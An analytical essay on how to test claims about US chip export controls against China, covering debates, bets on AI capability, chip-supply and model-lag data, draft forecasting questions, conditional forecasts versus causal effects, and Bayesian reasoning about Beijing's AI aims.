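On 14 May 2025, four speakers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore debated export controls under Open to Debate's question *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued that the U.S. could. Susan Thornton, a former diplomat, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argued that it could not.

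Gorman said that the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, and that an early lead grows over time. She quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Hurd called the chip controls one tool among several, meant to slow China down rather than stop it. He thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a very large advantage.

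Triolo replied that Washington had never clearly stated the goal of the controls, and that they had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Thornton argued that American companies would give up a third of the world's technology market, allies would resent the policy, and tension over Taiwan would grow. Both said that Chinese developers were only about three months behind. Gorman answered that this figure referred to AI models and that no expert thought China was three months from making the best chips, but the debaters never agreed on a measure.

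Thornton and Gorman agreed on more than the format encouraged them to explore. Thornton supported the 2019 restriction on selling China the most advanced chipmaking lithography machines because other countries had backed it. Gorman agreed that controls negotiated with allies would work better, but thought there was no time to wait for them. A joint statement could have started from these two points.

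A debate like this is enough to introduce an audience to the main arguments. An organiser can also search the transcript for claims to test. Triolo, for instance, said that Chinese companies had enough computing power for the next two to three generations of models. The organiser could turn that into a forecasting question by defining "generation" and listing the companies.

### What an audience vote measures

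The transcript contains no audience vote, and The Debrief's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War* reported that the debate ended "without a clear resolution". At some of its other events, Open to Debate polls the audience before and after the debate, and the side that changes the most minds wins. In one of these, the side opposing the motion won because its support rose from 11 to 30 per cent, although 62 per cent of the audience still supported the motion, down from 74.

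This rule favours whoever starts with fewer supporters. Bryan Caplan, an economist who had just won a debate with before-and-after voting, pointed out on Econlib that a speaker can't lose if nobody holds their position at the start. Epstein admits in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can "game" the votes at his debates. A supporter could do this by pretending to be undecided in the first vote.

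Even an honest vote measures persuasion, which depends on the speakers' skill and on who is in the room. The opinion of an audience in Baltimore doesn't change how export controls affect Chinese developers. A vote would also have combined different beliefs, since someone persuaded by Thornton that the controls cost too much might have voted "no" while still believing that they slow China down.

A motion can at least be worded so that it is easier to check later. The motion in Asia Society's *Will China Win the Race for Supremacy in the Semiconductor Production?* was that China would win the race "by 2030", but it left the speakers to argue about what "supremacy" meant.

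### Who changes their mind at a public event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured persuasion more closely. It surveyed people who came to an event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

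About 180 people attended, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range. This looks like a jump of 20 points, but it is a single step on the scale, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. People who already knew the arguments moved much less than newcomers:

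| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The groups started with similar estimates, so they diverged during the event. The fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

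The study had no comparison group, and its respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have raised their answers because they sensed what the speaker wanted. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. They also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and they take this as further evidence that beliefs had really changed, though a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right.

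The pattern is still plausible, and it fits the 2023 study, in which well-read participants changed little. A sponsor who judges an event by how many minds it changes should therefore expect the best results from the least informed audience. To find out how much the speaker affects the result, the sponsor could randomly assign people to hear Soares or a skeptic, with the same questions and survey.

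### How a bet reveals a probability

A bet puts a limit on what each person can believe, provided that they want to win. Someone who risks an amount L to win an amount W expects to break even when p × W = (1 − p) × L, where p is their probability of winning. This gives

p = L / (L + W)

In December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91 per cent chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000).

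Marcus's side of the bet reveals much less, because it is a good bet for him if he puts AI's chance anywhere below 91 per cent. The published terms also include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities, which makes it less painful to be wrong.

An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

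### Vague terms

Three of the ten tasks are to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and make "Nobel-caliber" discoveries, with little or no human help. Brundage can't win with the other seven tasks alone, so he needs at least one of these. Under the terms, a panel of judges with broad discretion makes the decision and can take months to do so. Marcus and Brundage defined a task on mathematical proofs more precisely, later clarifying that the AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20.

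Even a simple bet can lead to years of argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet Scott Alexander made with a reader called Vitor in June 2022 that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. For Alexander to win, the best image generator had to draw at least three of five described scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Because the stakes were equal, the bet showed only that Alexander thought he had a better than even chance of winning and that Vitor disagreed.

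Alexander claimed victory after three months. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who runs a company that evaluates AI, asked his staff to check the claim. They accepted one scene. In a second check in January 2024 they accepted two, and Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance that Chen would declare the bet won in 2023, according to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022).

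In June 2025, ChatGPT drew all five scenes. The agreed judge, a writer known as Gwern, allowed for a yellow tint that affected the ball's colour and ruled that Alexander had won.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed AI had mastered such pictures in general. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their systems on them. The same model failed four times in a row when Marcus asked it for a new scene that included a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander had also reported a harder scene that the model got wrong. A neutral judge could have avoided much of this dispute by writing the descriptions in advance and keeping them secret until the deadline.

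### Long horizons

People have less reason to take a bet seriously if it pays out decades later. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 payable in 2050 is worth only about $310 in 2026. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* acknowledges that incentives can be weak over long periods and offers a series of two-year contracts instead.

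A long bet can still be informative before it is settled if the test is clear and easy to repeat. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan reported the result in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* and wrote that he was surprised and dismayed.

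A bet is enough when two people disagree about something measurable within a few years. Asha and Bruno, the analysts in the earlier example, disagree about whether the capability lag will be under three months at the end of 2028. Asha puts the chance at 20 per cent and Bruno puts it at 60 per cent. If Bruno bets $40 that it will be, against Asha's $60, his break-even point is 40 per cent, halfway between their forecasts, and each expects to gain $20. They should also publish their forecasts, because the stakes show only that Bruno's probability is above 40 per cent and Asha's is below it.

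## Testing claims about the effects of export controls

Asha and Bruno can settle their bet on the capability lag without learning whether American export controls had any effect on it. To test the claim that "export controls work", an organiser has to split it into four claims:

1. The controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.
2. Having less computing power slows the best Chinese models.
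3. The controls do not speed up Chinese chip-making so much that China soon makes up the loss.
4. The overall effect serves the security aims that Washington gives for the controls.

Many people accept some of these claims and reject others. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chip-making over the medium and long term. An organiser who asked him only whether the controls work would learn very little from his answer.

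### The case for and against the controls

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, defends them in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He argues that the controls hurt more each year because leading models need ever more chips. In early 2025 a company like DeepSeek could still build a good model with relatively few, but he expects staying even six months behind to become much more expensive. He also points out that Chinese companies themselves complain of a shortage of computing power. He thinks that without the controls, state subsidies would have given China some of the world's largest data centres.

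The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, supported the controls in 2022 but began to have doubts when DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite them. He questions whether Washington can enforce the controls, and he thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly companies and armed forces put AI to use. McGuire replies that nobody could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster.

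Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, made the related argument that selling China an older Nvidia chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

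McGuire and Mallaby would make a good pair for an adversarial collaboration. They know the subject, neither sells chips, and Mallaby has already changed his mind once. The organiser would need to ask McGuire by what year the lag should have grown, because no earlier result can disprove a prediction that the controls will hurt later. Mallaby should say how large a lead would persuade him that the policy was working.

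### How much computing power China gets

Chinese developers can use Chinese-made chips, import licensed ones, buy smuggled ones or rent computers abroad. The figures for licensed imports are the best, but even these are disputed.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including that exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers and that the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. By July more Chinese companies had licences, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible.

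Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not only the H200.

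Many of the chips never reached a Chinese data centre. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites unnamed sources who say about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. One source said several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. Unofficial sellers in China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 per chip. Nvidia must therefore have recorded most of the stockpile as sales in another quarter, or not yet counted it as sold.

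McGuire expected H200 sales to give China a "massive boost", perhaps as large as a year of its own chip production. Huang wanted American companies to keep the Chinese market. Neither outcome was possible while Beijing refused the chips, so 2026 provides little evidence about the effects of large H200 sales.

Counting only restricted chips leaves out legal purchases. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

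Smuggling is the least certain part. CNA's sources mention small quantities that arrived through intermediaries but give no number. The unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in a year, which suggests the chips were scarce. But the price doesn't show how many were smuggled, because it could also have risen because demand grew while smuggling stayed the same.

Until November 2026, rented computing power was a large gap in the export controls. McGuire admitted that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

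BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of processing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports.

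The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, Nvidia's revenue will not show whether Chinese companies have lost computing power.

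### How far the best Chinese models trail

Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. But Chan attributes the shortage partly to money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some of the gap would therefore remain without export controls.

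Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with more efficient models and, according to American companies, with distillation. Chan thinks distillation helps only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations. If he is right, model quality depends less on computing power than a simple comparison of budgets suggests.

Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers compare. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index and publishes one estimate for China and another for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber tasks. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index that gives the gap in performance instead of months.

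| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models, on cyber tasks | Four to seven months |
| Caixin Global | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7 per cent |

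The four-month figure is often the wrong one for this dispute, because some American models are open-weight and some Chinese models are closed. AISI does compare Chinese models with American ones. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

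If the controls hurt more each year, the gap should grow, so the shrinking gap on cyber tasks counts somewhat against McGuire. This evidence is weak because Chinese companies could still rent American computing power at the time. AISI also warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities. It did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it had seen in two American models in April.

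A single Chinese model can also look close to the frontier or far behind it, so each side could honestly cite a result that supports its view. In July the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and published its results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government evaluation.

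Public forecasts tend to be about who leads in AI rather than the effect of export controls. For example, the State of AI website tracks a prediction that a Chinese lab will reach first place on a major leaderboard. The win must cover broad capability, survive routine updates and be strong enough to affect how practitioners see the model. Someone would have to judge whether that last condition was met. The prediction isn't conditional on US policy, so its result wouldn't show whether the controls had affected the lead.

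### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chip-making

Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, plans to deliver 500,000. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their production of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

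These figures are compatible with the forecast Anthropic cites, that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia sells far more chips worldwide, and each is more powerful.

Market share is a particularly poor measure of whether Chinese chip-making has sped up. Suppose Chinese companies sell 400,000 chips in China and foreign companies sell 600,000 there. If a new control blocks half of the foreign chips, the Chinese share rises from 40 to 57 per cent, even though Chinese factories have not made any more chips.

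The two sides should also separate controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them, because they have opposite effects on Huawei. Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while blocking advanced lithography machines makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to make enough chips for those customers. Chan calls this shortage of manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck in the near term. Someone could consistently support the controls on machines and oppose those on chips.

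Even a large rise in Chinese chip output would not show that the controls caused it. In 2014, China already planned to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan thinks the American restrictions made self-sufficiency a much higher priority for Beijing, and the timing fits his account. To test it, the two sides would have to agree on how fast Chinese production would have grown under the earlier plans. Beijing's limits on imports make this harder, because they also reserve customers for Chinese chip makers.

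### Three draft questions

The questions below are a starting point. The thresholds are close enough to current figures that informed people could reasonably disagree about the answers.

| Claim | Question | Data source | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Will the AI chips delivered to mainland China in 2027 have at least twice the total processing performance of those delivered in 2025? | IDC's sales by model, multiplied by each chip's published performance | 30 June 2028 | Three chip analysts: each side names one, and those two choose the third |
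| Best models | Will the best Chinese model trail the best American one by less than six months on 31 December 2028? | Epoch AI's index | 31 January 2029 | The arbiter, using Epoch AI's published scores |
| Chip-making | Will Huawei and Cambricon together deliver at least 2 million AI chips made in mainland China in 2027? | Company reports and IDC's sales figures | 30 June 2028 | The same three analysts |

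The rules for the question on computing power should say that a chip waiting in Hong Kong doesn't count until it crosses the border. The less powerful Nvidia cards that comply with the controls count. The question leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the parties need a separate estimate for them. Data from Malaysia may provide part of that estimate, since its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

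The lag needs an exact counting method. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8. The lag between the two releases was five months. But if no better Chinese model had appeared by 31 December, the lag counted to that date would have been more than eight months. For the draft question, the arbiter should start counting at the release of the first American model that scored at least as high as the best Chinese one, and stop at the date of the question.

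The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes the scores of both weaker and much stronger American models. The rules should make the central estimate the official score and set the day on which the arbiter will read it. They should also specify whether unreleased models count, because the lag will appear to shrink if an American company holds back its best model.

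The chip-making question uses the number of chips because companies report it, but a company could reach the threshold by making many weak ones. The analysts should publish an estimate of the chips' total processing performance as well. They may also have to decide whether a chip packaged in China from foreign parts was "made" there.

### Why conditional forecasts are not causal effects

An organiser might ask forecasters for the chance of a lag under six months if Washington tightens the controls, and the chance if it does not. The difference between the two forecasts can easily misstate the effect of tightening, even when both forecasts are perfect.

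Suppose that China's AI industry is either strong or weak, and that the two are equally likely. Washington is more likely to act if it faces a strong China. In either case, tightening reduces the chance of a small lag by 10 points:

| | Strong China | Weak China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington tightens | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a small lag with tightening | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a small lag without tightening | 70% | 20% |

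A forecaster who learns that Washington has tightened the controls should put the chance of a strong China at 80 per cent, because that is where most tightening happens. Without tightening, the chance is 20 per cent. The two forecasts are therefore

with tightening: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent

without tightening: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 per cent

Tightening appears to raise the chance of a small lag by 20 percentage points, although it lowers the chance by 10. The error arises because the share of strong worlds differs by 60 points between the two forecasts, and a small lag is 50 points more likely in a strong world than in a weak one. This difference adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 points to the true effect of −10.

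Scoring the forecasts won't reveal the problem, because 50 and 30 per cent are the correct answers to the questions the organiser asked. Someone who believed that tightening export controls helps China in every scenario could give the same two answers.

### Separating the effect from the reasons for acting

The easiest remedy is to ask for forecasts that also depend on the state of the world just before the decision. In the example, forecasters would estimate the chance of a small lag for each of the four combinations of a strong or weak China and a decision to tighten or not. Since the two worlds are equally likely, the organiser averages each row of the table. The averages are 35 per cent with tightening and 45 per cent without, which gives the correct effect, a reduction of 10 percentage points.

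Real forecasters can't directly observe whether China is strong. They might rely on a sign, such as recent chip output, that is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose Washington knows whether China is strong and acts on that knowledge. When the sign indicates a strong China, the correct forecast of a small lag is 57 per cent with tightening and 45 per cent without. When it indicates a weak China, the forecasts are 35 and 23 per cent. Tightening still appears to raise the chance by 12 points in both cases. The sign would have to be right about 94 per cent of the time before the apparent increase disappeared.

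The organiser should therefore record several indicators, including the current lag, Chinese chip output and the unofficial price of an H200 server, and collect the forecasts as close to the decision as possible. The forecasts should not be conditional on later events. For example, if forecasters assume a certain level of Chinese chip imports in the following year, they remove part of the effect the organiser wants to measure.

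It can be better to compare two nearly identical decisions that could have gone either way for reasons unrelated to Chinese AI. American policy in November 2026 offered several. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips and said he did not want to "insult China" just before a summit there. The Commerce Department's delays frustrated the treasury secretary. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of its new rule. An organiser could have asked how likely a small lag would be if Trump approved a particular limit before the summit, and how likely it would be if he approved the same limit three months later.

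China would be equally strong in both cases, so the forecasts would come closer to estimating a causal effect. But they would estimate only the effect of a three-month delay, which might be too small to detect in a lag measured two years later. The summit could also affect the result in other ways. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China's suspension of a ban on some critical mineral exports to the United States was about to expire, and a diplomatic quarrel could disrupt American supplies as well as Chinese ones.

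Individual licences may offer more comparisons. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If a backlog caused two similar Chinese companies to receive licences months apart, researchers could compare their progress during the gap. This comparison would be very weak so far because only about ten companies have been approved and few deliveries have been made.

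Researchers can use the real outcomes of past rule changes in place of forecasts, but most recent changes were too brief or had too little effect to be useful. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, probably too soon for a change in model quality to show. It also allowed sales of the H200, but few of those chips entered China for most of 2026. The rule on rented computing is more promising because it has a clear deadline in mid-February 2027 and affects some companies much more than others.

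The two sides could compare Chinese developers that rented most of their computing power abroad with those that mainly used chips in China. They should write down their predictions before the deadline. Suppose the first group's computing power falls by 30 per cent over the following year, while the second group's rises by 10 per cent. If the two groups had been growing at the same rate before, the rule reduced the first group's growth by about 40 percentage points. The researchers could then check whether that group's models also fell behind.

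Several things could spoil this comparison. Nvidia announced the end of its licensed shipments in the same week as the rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Companies may have moved their work early, since many expected a rule of this kind. BIS may grant many licences, or change the rule after receiving comments. A court challenge could also suspend the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers.

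### What a collaboration could settle by the end of 2028

Of the four claims, a collaboration is most likely to settle the one about computing power within two years, at least as it applies to the new rule on renting. Data centres must react by the February deadline, so the first effects should be visible in 2027. The main obstacle is access to records. American companies that send chips to the five listed countries must report their shipments to BIS each month, and cloud companies know who their customers are. Before paying for the rest of the project, a sponsor should find out whether an arbiter could see some of this information in confidence.

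The effect on the best models will take longer to measure. Developers need time to train new models, so a shortage of chips in 2027 may not affect the lag until later. Only a few Chinese companies build leading models, so one unexpected success could hide the effect. Chan expects the effect on chip-making over the medium and long term, so results by 2028 could not rule it out.

The claim about security depends on all of these facts and also on values. Chan names two aims for American policy: to keep American technology from supporting China's military and to keep an edge in the most advanced models. Suppose everyone agrees that the controls add four months to the lag until 2030 and help China make its own advanced chips by 2035 instead of 2040. One person may think the extra four months are worth it, while another may care more about American influence over Chinese chip supplies in the 2030s.

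Part of that disagreement is still about facts. Someone who expects AI to become decisive for military power before 2030 has a good reason to value an early lead, and the organiser can ask them to state that expectation as a forecast. The rest is about values, so the organiser can ask each participant for the smallest increase in the lag that would justify the controls at a stated cost. If one person answers two months and another answers two years, better data on chips will not resolve their disagreement.

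## Testing claims about China's intentions and about racing

Outsiders have to infer Beijing's aims for AI from what Chinese leaders say, fund and build, and American policy depends on those aims. A short American lead matters much more if Beijing is trying to build the most capable AI first than if it mainly wants more productive factories and hospitals.

### Two hypotheses about Beijing's aims

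According to the frontier hypothesis, Beijing is trying to build the most capable AI before anyone else. Its supporters can point out that in 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Supporters can attribute the lack of a giant Chinese computing cluster for AGI to the shortage of chips. They would also expect a government in a race to hide some of its activity.

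According to the diffusion hypothesis, Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, and that they are not aiming for AGI. He thinks they care most about efficient models, adoption and robots, partly because these suit a country with strong manufacturing and limited computing power.

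Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already done more to destabilise relations, since in Xi's place he would find it "nearly intolerable" (reported in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, 2025). The diffusion hypothesis could also explain this, because Chinese leaders who don't expect AGI to be decisive soon would have less reason to react.

The two sides need to agree on what "Beijing" means. For this dispute, it should mean the party leadership and the central government. The head of DeepSeek has said that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. But ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an essay on whether China is racing, warns against treating founders, officials and investors as one actor.

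The hypotheses also leave out some possibilities, such as Chinese leaders spreading AI through the economy now while keeping open the option of a dash for AGI later. Participants should give this scenario its own probability, because otherwise they will divide that probability between the two hypotheses in different ways. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the contrast between AGI and diffusion is real but argues that it obscures more basic questions, such as how well each country's industrial policy and capital markets support the spread of AI.

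### Six observations from 2025 and 2026

1. The AI+ Initiative, the government's 2025 plan for using AI across the economy, contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It does describe AI as "a new focus of international competition", as Werbach notes.
2. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, without committing itself to any of them.
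3. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips.
4. Large sums go to many industries at once. A Bank of China programme announced in January 2025 is worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, and covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and algorithms.
5. The government has made no concerted move to pool computing power for a single project. It also left most of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong.
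6. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main field of strategic competition between great powers, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin'den ABD'li teknoloji devlerinin yapay zeka çağrısına sert analiz*.

All of these observations are possible under either hypothesis. A government racing for AGI could still publish a plan for AI in factories, and a government that only wanted better factories would still need chips. The strength of each observation as evidence therefore depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other.

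### How far evidence should move each side

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the frontier hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the diffusion hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 favours the frontier hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours diffusion. To update a forecast, a participant converts it to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

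Suppose Clara gives the frontier hypothesis a probability of 80 per cent, Daniel gives it 20 per cent, and both give the rest to diffusion. Clara's odds on the frontier hypothesis are 4 to 1 and Daniel's are 1 to 4. If they see evidence that is three times as likely under the frontier hypothesis as under diffusion, their odds rise to 12 to 1 and 3 to 4, which are probabilities of 92 and 43 per cent. The gap between them narrows from 60 percentage points to almost 50.

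Evidence twenty times more likely under the frontier hypothesis than under the alternative would raise the odds to 80 to 1 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 99 and 83 per cent, so Daniel would now believe the hypothesis he had doubted. A speech by a senior official could hardly be such strong evidence, but an order that companies hand over their chips to a national AGI project might be. ChinaTalk names a similar sign, a radical centralisation of resources together with a change in public statements.

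### Why the sides disagree about the ratio

In this calculation, Clara and Daniel move closer because they agree about what the evidence is worth. Real opponents often don't. Here are invented ratios that each might give to the six observations:

| Observation | Clara's ratio | Daniel's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A promise to "explore" general AI | 1 | 1 |
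| "Extraordinary measures" on chips | 2 | 1 |
| Money spread over many industries | 1 | 1/2 |
| No pooling of computing power | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The security minister's remark | 4 | 1 |
| All six multiplied together | 3 | 1/16 |

After the same six facts, Clara rises to 92 per cent and Daniel falls to 1.5 per cent. Each has updated correctly by their own ratios, and they are about 91 points apart. More facts of this kind would probably separate them further.

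The table does show Clara and Daniel which evidence to examine first. Their totals differ by a factor of 48, and the minister's remark and the computing power together account for a factor of 12. Clara may think a security minister would rarely speak this way unless the leadership saw AI as a contest to be first, while Daniel may think security ministers talk about most new technologies like this. They could check by collecting what Chen and his predecessor said about other technologies, such as quantum computing.

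Multiplying the ratios also exaggerates the evidence when observations overlap. If the government has already decided to spread AI through many industries, funding spread across them is expected and adds little evidence. For each new observation, participants should ask how likely it is given the ones they have already counted. If Daniel decided that the funding added no evidence beyond the AI+ Initiative, his combined ratio would change from 1/16 to 1/8 and his forecast from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

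### Secrecy and deception

If Beijing has no project to pool computing power, analysts will find none. If Beijing is racing, they will find none only if it has hidden the project or has not started it, perhaps because it lacks chips. The ratio for finding nothing is therefore the chance that a racing government would have no visible project, which Clara puts at three in four and Daniel at one in four.

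Their disagreement about Beijing's aims is now partly about how well China could hide a very large data centre. People who study satellite images, electricity supply or chip shipments can help assess this, even if they know nothing about Chinese politics.

This ratio can't rise above 1. Perfect secrecy would make the absence of a visible project worthless as evidence, but it would not make it a sign of racing. Team B came close to treating a lack of evidence as a sign of a hidden program when it assessed Soviet submarine detection.

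Deception is a bigger concern with officials' statements. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's imaginary Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm Washington. A government that was racing would have good reason to say this, and so would one that meant it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

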